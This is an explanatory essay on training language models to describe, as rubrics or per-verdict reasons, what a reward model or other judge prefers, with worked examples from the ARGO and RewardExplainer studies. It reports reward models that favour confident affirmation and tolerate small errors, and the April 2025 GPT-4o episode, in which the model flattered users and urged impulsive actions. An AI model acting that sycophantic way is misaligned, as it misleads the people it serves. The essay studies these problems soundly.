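# Training language models to describe what a judge prefers

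## The problem: verdicts without reasons

Chatbot developers learn what people want largely by having a person read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two answers to the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence that recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other has headings, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits and a closing remark that persistent trouble can be worth taking to a clinician. If a paid rater picks the longer answer, the developer's records contain the question, both answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it.

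The rater may have wanted more advice, found the layout professional, thought it responsible to mention a clinician, or been in a hurry and chosen the longer answer. Any of these reasons would produce the same mark, but a chatbot trained to please a rater who likes advice will write differently from one trained to please a rater who likes length.

A recent line of research tries to infer a judge's criteria from its verdicts. The researchers train a language model, the *explainer*, to describe in plain words what the judge prefers. They treat the judge under study, the *target judge*, as a black box, meaning they can see its choices but not how it makes them. The target judge may be one person, a group of people or another model.

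### From comparisons to a reward model

People are too slow to judge everything that a language model writes during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 60,000 human choices for summaries, but each training run went through two million generated texts. The usual remedy is to fit a *reward model* to the human comparisons and have it give each answer a single numerical score in place of the raters' judgments.

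The link between scores and choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the reward model gives the long answer about sleep 1.8 and the short one 0.6. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the long answer 77 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50. Only the difference counts, as Lambert points out: add ten to both scores and the prediction stays where it was.

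Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices probable. Developers usually take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number, and penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty here is 0.26 if the rater picked the long answer and 1.46 if the rater picked the short one. In the second case, training would push the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order. After many thousands of such corrections, the model can score answers that no human has seen, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score well.

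Nobody states a criterion at any stage of this process. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers only to pick the best of four texts, partly because people had found it hard to give consistent scores on an absolute scale. The labellers' standards also varied. On these four-way choices, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and with the hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. A reward model reduces all of these judgements to a single number for each text. Two answers may both receive 1.8, one for being correct and the other for being well laid out, and the score doesn't show the difference. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) lists answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the things such models pick up by accident.

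### Rubrics and graders

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. In *RubricArmor* (2026), each criterion is a requirement that an answer either meets or fails. A language model checks each requirement, and the score is the fraction met. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a more general form, in which each criterion has a weight and the score is the weighted sum.

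A rubric for the sleep question might give three points for specific steps, two for headings and lists, and one for advice on when to see a doctor. The long answer would get all six points and the short one three. A *grader* is a language model that judges answers by a rubric or a looser description. Graders don't have to add up points. Developers often give a grader both answers and some instructions, then ask which answer is better, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Lambert reprints a widely used set of instructions to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, among other things, and to ignore length.

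Those instructions prescribe what the grader should look for in a good answer. The explainer instead starts from existing verdicts and has to write a rubric that accounts for them, including any preferences that nobody would have prescribed. If the target judge favours long answers, an accurate rubric will list length as a merit, even if the developer dislikes that preference.

### The training loop

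The studies differ in whom they describe and in how long the descriptions are, but most build on the same loop.

1. The researchers collect pairs of answers and record which one the target judge picks in each.
2. The explainer writes several candidate descriptions of what the judge prefers.
3. The grader reads one description at a time and judges the pairs by it, without seeing the target judge's verdicts.
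4. The researchers compare the two sets of verdicts. The share of pairs on which grader and target judge pick the same answer is the description's *agreement*.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the explainer so that descriptions with high agreement become more likely, and the next round begins.

Suppose the explainer writes three descriptions and the grader tries each on 200 pairs. The grader matches the target judge on 124, 148 and 130 pairs, or 62%, 74% and 65%. Random guessing would reach 50%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. The algorithm makes the wording of the second description, which beat the 67% average, somewhat more probable and the wording of the other two somewhat less probable. After many rounds, the researchers measure agreement again on *held-out data*, comparisons not used in training, because a description can also score well by fitting quirks of the training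 pairs.

The adjustment in the last step uses reinforcement learning, in which the learner produces something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Most neural network training instead computes a gradient, the direction in which each internal weight should move to reduce the error, by tracing the error back through every step of the calculation. That tracing is blocked here for two reasons. Text is discrete, so one can replace "concise" with "brief" but cannot move one per cent of the way between them. The grader is also often a black box that takes in text and returns a verdict, without showing how the verdict would have changed had the description been slightly different. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it needs only the score of the finished text.

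*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs this loop on OpenAI's reward models under the name ARGO. It notes that other searches, some of them gradient-based, could serve the same objective. For instance, an experimenter with full access to the grader could tune a string of numbers instead of words. That might raise agreement, but nobody could read the result, and the aim was to produce a readable description.

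The explainer is rewarded only for agreement between the grader's choices and the judge's, and this restriction matters more than the choice of algorithm. A true description tends to score well because it helps the grader choose as the judge did, but a false description that helps just as much gets the same score. Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models existed.

### Policy capturing

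In 1923 Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, proposed using linear equations to work out "what is on the corn judge's mind". *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) counts this as a forerunner of a research programme on expert judgement. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond began that programme in the 1950s by studying how clinicians use the information in front of them. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) calls his work the precursor of much "policy capturing", which aims to capture a judge's policy from the judge's decisions. Notes from the Brunswik Society (2022) trace the use of regression to "capture the policy of a single rater" to a suggestion by Joe Ward.

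The method takes a list of cues, say test scores, and finds the weights that best reproduce the judge's ratings:

$$J = A_1X_1 + A_2X_2 + \dots + A_kX_k$$

J is the judgement, each X is a cue and each A is its weight. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, had judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine such cues, then repeat the ratings some days later to measure their consistency. For one judge, the fitted equation correlated 0.948 with the ratings, which left practically nothing to explain after allowing for the judge's own inconsistency. For another, the correlation was 0.829, and about 18% of the variation remained unexplained after the same allowance.

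Hoffman asked each judge to distribute 100 points over the cues according to importance, and compared the result with the fitted weights. The second judge's points came close to the weights, but the first judge's did not, even though the equation reproduced the first judge's ratings almost perfectly. A counselling psychologist who rated sociability described an elaborate procedure in which some scores mattered only in pairs and only at the extremes. Hoffman's model of that procedure correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman suspected that people like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but added that a sample of one proves little. Still, his results are a reason to infer criteria from verdicts even when the judge can explain them, which a reward model can't do because it only returns a number.

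The fitted weights don't reveal how a judge reaches a rating. Suppose the formula X + Y predicts a judge's ratings. For positive scores, the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY predicts them equally well, because it is the same quantity written differently. Nobody could tell from the ratings which calculation the judge performs, if the judge performs either. Even when prediction is perfect, Hoffman wrote, "one cannot conclude that the mental process has been 'discovered'." He called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they have the same chemical formula, but their crystals differ. Similarly, a model can predict a judge's ratings correctly without showing the mental process behind them.

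This did not trouble Hoffman, who argued that models exist to predict and to yield testable consequences, and need not resemble anything inside the judge. For a while, the evidence supported his view. Dawes reports that linear models of judges regularly predict real outcomes better than the judges themselves (Goldberg found this for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists), apparently because the equation applies the judge's policy without the day-to-day inconsistency. Others wanted more than prediction. Brehmer (1994), in *The Psychology of Linear Judgment Models*, held that relating cues to judgements is too narrow a basis for understanding human judgement, and that a theory must represent the task as well as the judge.

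### Agreement and recovery

Whether Hoffman was right to be calm depends on the purpose of the description. A description used only to predict more verdicts of the same kind just has to agree with the judge's verdicts. Finding out whether a reward model rewards flattery, or how a chatbot trained on it will turn out, requires *recovery*, which means finding the criteria that actually drive the verdicts.

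Recovery in this sense requires less than finding Hoffman's "mental process". Whether the judge adds X to Y or takes a square root doesn't matter, since the two formulas give the same answer for every possible X and Y. Problems arise when two descriptions predict the same verdicts on the available pairs but different verdicts elsewhere. Suppose a target judge always picks the answer with more specific steps, and in 90 of 100 pairs that answer is also the longer one. A grader given the description "prefers the longer answer" will agree with the judge on 90% of the pairs, even though the description is wrong. Testing on held-out pairs from the same pool won't reveal the error, because the two features coincide there too. Exposing it requires varying one feature without the other, for instance by padding an answer with empty sentences and checking whether the verdict changes.

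Hoffman also considered a version of this problem. He asked whether an equation fitted to a judge's ratings of intelligence might credit the father's IQ when the judge had used only school marks, because the two are correlated. He showed algebraically that when the equation includes both cues, a cue related to the ratings only through the other gets no weight. This works for nine test scores on a printed profile, where the experimenter has a number for everything the judge saw. But two chatbot answers differ in tone, order, accuracy, length and many other ways that no one has listed. The explainer must identify the cues as well as weigh them, and if it misses the one the judge used, it will credit a correlated one instead.

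Low agreement does not show that a description is false, because the target judge may be inconsistent, as Hoffman's judges were, or the grader may apply a correct description badly. High agreement can also come partly from the grader's own standard for a good answer, which may resemble the judge's even without the description.

The summaries in Ziegler and colleagues show why the difference matters. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Models trained on the labellers' choices mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. The researchers offered two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, so the labellers may have been rewarding accuracy as instructed. Or some of them may have been checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, in which case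 they were rewarding copying itself. A rubric that named either criterion could have agreed well with the same choices, but a rubric for accuracy would favour an accurate summary in the model's own words, while a rubric for copying would mark it down.

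## One rubric for a whole reward model: OpenAI's ARGO

OpenAI's reward models learn from millions of human judgements, and Sodhi and colleagues wanted to find out what the models had learned besides the qualities their developers intended. A hand-written rubric is easy to read, but its writer has usually checked it against only a few human preferences. ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) uses reinforcement learning to look for a readable rubric that also reproduces the reward model's choices. A single rubric has to cover a whole domain, such as chat.

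The work came out in March 2026 on a research blog that OpenAI describes as "informal updates". Sodhi and colleagues leave out much that a journal would ask for, including the names of their models and the size of their datasets.

### Matching the strength of a preference

Agreement measures only whether the grader and the target judge pick the same answer, while ARGO trains on how close their probabilities are. For each pair of answers, the reward model gives a probability p that answer 1 beats answer 2. The grader, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it decides, reads the rubric and gives its own probability q. The explainer has to find the rubric that brings q closest to p, on average over the dataset.

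Sodhi and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. With only two possible outcomes it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the reward model gives answer 1 a probability of 0.80. The grader gives it 0.70 under rubric A and 0.95 under rubric B. With natural logarithms,

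$$\text{A: } 0.80\ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.70} + 0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.30} \approx 0.107 - 0.081 = 0.026$$

$$\text{B: } 0.80\ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.95} + 0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.05} \approx -0.137 + 0.277 = 0.140$$

Both rubrics lead to the same verdict, so agreement alone can't show which is better. Rubric A scores better because the reward model gave answer 2 a 20% chance, and rubric B lowers that to 5%.

The objective can even favour a rubric that picks the wrong winner. Suppose the reward model is nearly undecided, at 0.55. A grader that gives 0.45 picks the other answer but has a divergence of only 0.020, while a grader that gives 0.95 picks the right one and has a divergence of 0.688. The training objective therefore differs slightly from the measure Sodhi and colleagues report in their tests, which is plain agreement on the winner. Matching probabilities still suits their purpose, because a reward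 model that barely favours flattery and one that strongly favours it can pick the same winners, and only the probabilities distinguish them.

Human labels lack this information because they record each user's choice as 1 or 0. If the 0.80 becomes a 1, the formula reduces to −ln q, the same penalty that developers use to fit reward models. Rubric A's penalty would then be 0.36 and rubric B's only 0.05, so the overconfident rubric would score better. If a hundred users judged the same pair and eighty of them picked answer 1, rubric A would again have the lower average penalty. Datasets rarely have a hundred users per pair, whereas the reward model provides its estimate of 0.80 immediately.

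Sodhi and colleagues do not explain how they get a probability from a grader that reasons in words. One way would be to run it several times on the same pair and count the verdicts.

### How the explainer searches

Each round of ARGO has four steps. The first three follow the basic loop: the explainer writes candidate rubrics, each rubric gets a score for how close it brings the grader to the reward model, and an update makes high-scoring rubrics more probable. The explainer's instructions let it choose any criteria, and a typical candidate lists several (such as correctness, structure and appearance), describes each one and gives a scoring scheme. The fourth step, which the basic loop lacks, is a review of the round's attempts, which is used to rewrite the explainer's prompt with notes on what worked and what failed.

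Rewriting the prompt can speed up the search. Suppose the best rubrics in one round all penalised long refusals and the worst all counted spelling mistakes. A rewritten prompt can give the explainer both facts at once, while each round's weight update only slightly changes the rubrics it tends to write.

It also makes the source of the improvement harder to identify. Rubrics got better during training, but Sodhi and colleagues also saw gains from different rewrites of the prompt within the same stretch of training. Repeatedly rewriting the prompt without changing the explainer's weights might have produced part or most of the improvement. They report no such run, so their results don't establish that the explainer needed training.

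To track progress, they took the top 50 rubrics from each stretch of training and measured their agreement with the reward model on held-out data. Both the average and the highest agreement among the 50 rose. They don't specify how they chose the 50. If they ranked rubrics by this same measure, the figures are somewhat inflated, because the top scores among many candidates are partly luck. But that luck would not easily explain the rise if each stretch had about the same number of candidates.

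### Ordinary users and experts

Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two chat reward models. One had learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users, the other from experts who know OpenAI's policies better. With each model, they scored pairs of chatbot answers, then had the explainer look for a rubric that matched the scores.

The ordinary users' rubric has eight headings. The first three are relevance, concrete deliverables (such as code, lists and names) and proactive help. The explainer wrote "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" beside concrete deliverables. Accuracy and sound reasoning come fourth, ahead of tone, clarity, variety and compliance with the requested format. The experts' rubric has six headings. The first is delivering exactly what the user asked for, at a proportionate length, and the second is factual and technical integrity. The rest are following explicit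 instructions, natural language, safety and remembering the user's earlier preferences, in that order.

Apart from these headings, the rubrics list narrower habits, which Sodhi and colleagues call biases. Several of them pull in opposite directions.

| | Ordinary users' reward model | Experts' reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Penalises refusal to guess when the user invites speculation | Favours one targeted question over a half-answer |
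| Extra suggestions | Favours relevant ones, even unasked | Penalises them when they overshadow the request |
| Facts | Tolerates small errors in a concrete answer | Favours a short refusal over invented details |
| Tone | Favours confidence and affirmation of the user's view | Favours natural wording without needless validation |

A user might write that their laptop keeps shutting down, so the battery must be dying. A good answer by the ordinary users' rubric accepts the diagnosis and lists the steps for replacing the battery, while a good one by the experts' rubric might ask whether the laptop gets hot before it shuts down.

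Sodhi and colleagues take the first of these rubrics as a warning. A chatbot trained to score well on the ordinary users' reward model could learn to confidently give people exactly what they ask for, with errors that only a careful reader would notice. Training would exaggerate this tendency, because it pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest.

They compare this with an episode from April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was markedly sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and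 other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

That split between users and experts looks a lot like the split between the two rubrics. This makes the ordinary users' rubric more believable, but it is only a resemblance. Sodhi and colleagues do not claim that their reward model played a part in the GPT-4o episode, and they did not train a chatbot on either model.

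They acknowledge that the comparison between the populations is flawed because the two groups saw different questions and answers. Differences between the rubrics therefore reflect the material as well as taste. If the experts' questions more often called for a web search, more of their rubric would be about chatbots that falsely claim to have searched, even if ordinary users dislike such claims just as much. Scoring one shared set of pairs with both reward models would have removed some of the doubt, though the models would still have learned from different material.

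A rubric also depends on the grader that uses it, because the explainer is rewarded for moving the grader's judgments closer to the reward model's. If the grader already penalizes factual errors as harshly as the reward model does, a line about accuracy adds nothing. If it penalizes padding less than the reward model does, the rubric needs a forceful line against padding. A criterion's prominence may therefore reflect the gap between the grader and the reward model, and accuracy might rank fourth in the ordinary users' rubric only because the grader already penalized errors without being told to. The experts' list of biases includes a column of "correction" strategies, with entries such as a preference for the fix first and extra tips later, which read more like instructions for a grader than a description of a reward model. Sodhi and colleagues describe only one grader. Repeating the search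 with a second grader that has different tendencies would help, since criteria that appeared with both would more likely reflect the reward model.

Some entries are oddly specific. Under one, the chatbot should keep to a style of "extreme examples" if the user once asked for them. Under another, it can say that it has "pinned" something if the metaphor is obvious. These look like leftovers from particular conversations, which don't belong in a rubric for a whole reward model. The experts' rubric also includes a rule that the chatbot should match the user's language, but its list of biases says a mismatch is tolerated if the answer is fluent. The second entry may describe a real exception in the reward model's behavior, or the explainer may have written inconsistent entries.

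### From caps and weights to plain criteria

Training ran for 1,000 steps. Accuracy rose sharply twice for the experts' reward model, and Sodhi and colleagues compare the rubrics from before, between and after the two jumps.

Rubrics from the first 200 steps relied on "gates", rules that cap an answer's score whatever its other merits. An answer could score at most 3 points overall if it invented references or gave instructions that facilitate harm, and at most 4 if it was in the wrong language. Claims about the chatbot's own abilities were scored on a graded scheme. Saying "I just checked latest data" when the chatbot couldn't have checked triggered the cap of 3, while offering to look something up led to at most a slight deduction.

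Such rules can let a single misreading reverse the verdict. Suppose one answer deserves 8 points and its rival 5. The better answer offers to look up a price, but the grader misreads the offer as a claim to have already looked it up. The cap then lowers that answer's score to 3, and the weaker answer wins. Without the cap, the same misreading might have lowered the score by only a point, leaving the better answer ahead.

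From step 200 to step 599, the rubric used percentage weights instead. Task fulfilment counted for 30%, accuracy for 20%, obedience to instructions and conciseness for 15% each, clarity for 10%, and tone and safety for 5% each. For creative tasks, the rubric added 10% for creativity, and the grader had to rescale the weights to total 100%, which lowered task fulfilment to about 27%. The rubric also had special profiles for storytelling and for sensitive subjects such as medicine and law.

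After step 600 the explainer dropped most of the caps and weights. Its rubrics from then on describe what counts and leave the grader to combine the criteria into a verdict. Sodhi and colleagues credit the simpler form with better accuracy on new pairs. Some outside support comes from *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), which examined how changes to rubrics affect automatic grading of essays and of instruction following. According to the summary in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), that study found that examples, added context and a separate check for each criterion tended to help, while greater complexity hurt. Those graders were meant to match human ratings rather than a reward model, but a grader that has trouble applying many rules would have it in either case.

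As the rubrics became simpler and better at predicting the reward model, they also became less specific about what it prefers. A weight of 20% on accuracy and 15% on conciseness is a testable claim about the reward model. A list of headings without weights doesn't specify how the reward model balances accuracy against brevity, so the grader decides that for each pair, in a way nobody has written down.

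The change also doesn't show whether the reward model uses sharp cut-offs. It may have none, and the explainer may have learned this. Or it may give very low scores to any answer with an invented reference, and the explainer may have dropped the rule because the grader kept misapplying it.

### Pretty pages with broken buttons

Sodhi and colleagues also tried ARGO on web design, comparing pairs of pages with the same content but different visual presentation. The target reward model was trained on human raters' comparisons of how pages look. The rubrics gave most weight to content quality, layout and typography, and less to usability and whether things worked. In one example, the reward model favoured a page with a stronger layout even though some of its buttons were broken.

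Sodhi and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers would need another reward model, or some other check, for whether a page works. The result is less impressive as a discovery about the reward model, since the raters had compared aesthetics and a model trained on their choices would be expected to put looks first. It is more useful as a check on the method, because this is the one case in the study where an outsider could have guessed the right answer beforehand, and the explainer found it.

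The prominence of content quality is harder to explain. If two pages have the same content, a criterion about content gives both the same points and can't affect which one wins. Perhaps the pages differed slightly in their wording or pictures, and the reward model responded to that. But the explainer is rewarded for agreement, so training doesn't push it to delete a plausible criterion that never changes a verdict. A reader of the finished rubric would then take that criterion for something that affects the reward model's judgments.

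### What the 76% measures

For the ordinary users, Sodhi and colleagues also trained rubrics directly on people's recorded choices instead of the reward model's labels. These rubrics reached about 64% accuracy on held-out pairs by the end of training, compared with about 76% for rubrics trained on the reward model's labels. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives the explainer a cleaner signal by smoothing out the noise in human choices.

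Whether the numbers support this depends on whose verdicts counted as correct in the test. In the main results, accuracy means agreement with the original reward model, and Sodhi and colleagues name no other standard for this comparison. If they used the reward model here too, the test favoured the rubrics trained on the reward model's choices over those trained on users' choices. The 12-point gap would then show mainly that users' choices don't always match the reward model's.

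They may instead have tested each set of rubrics on labels of its own kind. In that case the gap could appear without any difference in the rubrics. Take a rubric that matches the reward model on 76% of pairs, and suppose that a single user's choice matches the reward model on 77%, with the two kinds of mismatch unrelated. The rubric agrees with the user when both match the reward model or when both depart from it:

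$$0.76 \times 0.77 + 0.24 \times 0.23 \approx 0.64$$

The same rubric would score 76% against the reward model and 64% against the users. Noise in human labels does lower agreement in this way. In the instruction-following tests in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, graders with a single overall rubric agreed with the human score significantly more often when all three human raters agreed with each other.

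The result would be impressive if both sets were tested against users' own choices, because a rubric learned from the reward model would then predict people better than one learned from the people themselves. But 76% would be high for that task. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics from several methods on held-out preference labels from four public datasets, three labelled by people and one by an AI model. Average accuracy with three different graders ranged from 63.0% to 70.5%. The 64% is within that range, but the 76% is well above it. Datasets can differ in difficulty, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it fits better with a test against the reward model.

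### How good is the grader without a rubric?

Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well the grader does with no rubric, which Sodhi and colleagues don't report. A modern language model can predict human preferences fairly well without a rubric, and a rubric can make its predictions worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict human choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two chatbots. It was right on 67.1% of pairs with no rubric, but on only 55.2% when it first wrote a rubric from the question alone. Writing the rubric after seeing sample answers gave 64.7%, and only a lengthy process of splitting and filtering the criteria raised accuracy to 73.7%.

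ARGO's users come from a similar setting, so a grader with no rubric might well have beaten the 64%, if that number refers to human choices. The 76% could be a large or small gain over a grader with no rubric. The rubrics did steadily better during training with the same grader, which shows that their wording affects the verdicts, but the early ones may not have helped at all. Roy and colleagues hold that a useful rubric should improve on the same grader without it, and found that their own repaired rubrics failed to do so with one smaller grader.

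A baseline of this kind would show how much the rubric contributes to prediction. Other tests are needed to check whether its criteria accurately describe the reward model, and Sodhi and colleagues don't report those either. They could have planted a criterion, for example by adding a fixed bonus to the score of every answer that ends with a question, and then checked whether the explainer found it. A bonus that changed only a few verdicts would have been more informative than an obvious one, because the biases worth worrying about may be subtle.

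They could also have tested the rubrics by editing answers. According to the experts' rubric, the reward model favours refusals of fewer than 60 words. Anyone with access to the model could lengthen a 50-word refusal to 70 words without changing its substance and see whether the score drops. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its training method on such edits. Until somebody tests ARGO's rubrics this way, it is reasonable to suspect sycophancy in the ordinary users' reward model, but the suspicion remains unconfirmed.

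### The limits that the researchers name

Sodhi and colleagues mention two limitations. One is that a single rubric works when preferences are fairly uniform across a domain, but is too coarse for a mixture of, say, sales reports and legal documents, where the same reader may want quite different things. They propose combining shared criteria with a part that varies with the question. The special profiles for storytelling and sensitive subjects in the middle phase of training were a rough version of this, but the explainer stopped producing them as its accuracy improved.

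They are also unsure whether anyone can use the rubrics to change a chatbot's behaviour. A developer can easily delete a criterion they dislike, but the grader may still apply it, or the chatbot may learn the same behaviour from another line. Sodhi and colleagues call for experiments that edit a rubric, train a chatbot against the edited version and measure what changes, including any new faults. An obvious test would be to remove the line that allows minor inaccuracies in concrete answers. The chatbot might then invent fewer facts, or it might start refusing questions it could have answered.

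## Explaining single verdicts and testing them by rewriting: RewardExplainer

ARGO's rubrics were never tested by editing answers, but He and colleagues make this test part of their explainer's training. The explainer reads two answers that a reward model has scored and writes a few short reasons why one scored higher. A language model edits the answers to test each reason, and the explainer learns from the reasons that pass.

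In one example, the task is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The solution is −1, and both answers get it wrong. One works through several steps to reach 24, while the other just gives 4 with a stated confidence of 95%. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave the worked answer 4.81 and the bare one 2.39. One reason the explainer gave was that the higher-scored answer explains its solution step by step. When the editing model removed the steps, the score fell by 3.59, well below that of the bare answer. A developer would want to know that this reward model rewards worked steps even when they lead to a wrong result.

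### Adding a behaviour and taking it away

He and colleagues call each reason a *mechanism*, a short phrase that names one behaviour an editor could add to an answer or remove from it, such as using bullet points.

The explainer first learns to imitate mechanisms that GPT-4o writes for 4,825 pairs of answers. GPT-4o is told which answer the reward model preferred in each pair, and its prompt instructs it to explain that preference rather than decide which answer is better. The prompt also allows for unflattering reasons, such as needless length. Because GPT-4o has no other information about the reward model, the explainer can only learn to imitate GPT-4o's guesses at this stage.

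The explainer then writes four batches of mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs, using sampling settings that give varied output. After dropping duplicates, He and colleagues have a language model check each mechanism against both answers. The behaviour it describes must be clearly present in the higher-scored answer and absent or much weaker in the lower-scored one. The model also picks out the phrases that show the behaviour.

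GPT-5.4-mini makes two edits around those phrases. It adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, with instructions to leave everything else alone, including mistakes. Each result is meant to be a *counterfactual rewrite*, an edited answer in which one feature changes and the rest stays as it was. The reward model then scores the rewrites. If y<sup>H</sup> is the higher-scored answer, y<sup>L</sup> the lower-scored one, r the score and m the mechanism, the two changes in score are

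$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = r(y^L_{+m}) - r(y^L), \qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = r(y^H_{-m}) - r(y^H)$$

A mechanism passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

The two answers about sleep from earlier can serve as an example, with the long one scoring 1.8 and the short one 0.6. All the scores here are invented.

| Mechanism | Short answer after adding it | Long answer after removing it | Result |
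|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests seeing a clinician if the trouble persists | 0.6 → 0.9 | 1.8 → 1.5 | Passes both tests |
| Organises the advice under headings | 0.6 → 0.5 | 1.8 → 1.3 | Fails when added |

The headings fail because a heading above a single sentence looks silly. The reward model in this example rewards headings only in answers long enough to need them. A mechanism that fails the rewriting test can therefore still correctly explain the verdict it was written for.

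### Training on passes and failures

For each pair of answers, He and colleagues put all the mechanisms that passed both tests into a chosen set, M⁺, and an equal number of the others into a rejected set, M⁻. They train on these sets with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised DPO to train chatbots directly on people's choices between answers, without fitting a separate reward model first. Here the choices are between sets of explanations, and the editing tests make them. The loss, averaged over all the training examples, is

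$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(M^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(M^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(M^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the question and its two answers. A set of mechanisms has probability π<sub>θ</sub> under the explainer being trained and π<sub>ref</sub> under a copy frozen at the end of the imitation stage. The constant β, which He and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the explainer may drift from the frozen copy.

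Before DPO begins, the explainer and the copy are identical, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the chosen set about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected set a twentieth as likely, the logarithms of those ratios are about 2 and −3. The bracketed term is then about 5, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.5), or 0.474. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives an update more weight when the model still ranks the rejected text above the chosen one.

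This is offline preference optimisation, not online reinforcement learning. The explainer writes its candidates before DPO starts, the edits and rescoring happen once, and training runs over a fixed file of results. In ARGO, by contrast, the explainer writes new rubrics in every round and learns from their scores. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that repeating DPO with fresh samples often improves on a single offline pass. He and colleagues report only a single pass, so if DPO shifts the explainer towards a new style of mechanism, no later test corrects it. But a single pass takes less compute, and the DPO stage for the two smaller explainers takes about two hours on one graphics processor.

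RewardExplainer also reports the explainer's performance before and after DPO, a comparison that the ARGO study lacks. Any difference must come from DPO, which trains the explainer on test results.

### Results on 300 new pairs

He and colleagues tested explainers for three publicly available reward models, each on 300 pairs of answers that the explainer had not seen in training. The explainer wrote three mechanisms per pair, and GPT-5-mini did the editing. The figures below are for the smallest explainer, Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters.

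| Mechanisms that pass both tests | After imitation | After DPO | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 32.33% | 48.44% | 35.57% |
| Skywork | 27.14% | 41.43% | 35.00% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 37.96% | 42.86% | 38.11% |

DPO helped in every case, and on all three reward models the small explainer outperformed its teacher, GPT-4o. The gain on RM-Mistral-7B was modest but seems real, since the explainer beat GPT-4o by about six percentage points on average when He and colleagues repeated that training with three random seeds. Larger explainers were not clearly better. Gemma4-12B, three times the size, reached 45.44% on FsfairX and 38.04% on Skywork.

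More than half of the mechanisms still fail, even in the best case. Someone who asks for three reasons behind a verdict should expect one or two to pass the editing test, and can't tell which without running it. That weakens one of the arguments for training an explainer, which was to avoid editing and rescoring every new pair.

Some of the failures are weak evidence about the reward model. Nearly all the FsfairX percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 900, the full set of mechanisms, so the failures probably include mechanisms that the editing model declined to apply or that failed the check on the two answers. The rejected sets in training may contain such mechanisms too. If so, DPO partly trains the explainer to name differences that are easy to see and edit. This would raise the pass rate without making the explainer any better at identifying what the reward model prefers, and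 He and colleagues give no breakdown that would separate the two effects.

Removing a behaviour can also fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which tests language models' explanations of their own answers, points out that a model may infer a deleted fact from the remaining text. For example, it may infer a person's race from their name after an editor has removed the mention of race. Similarly, an answer may still look well organised after its headings are removed, because its paragraphs follow the old outline.

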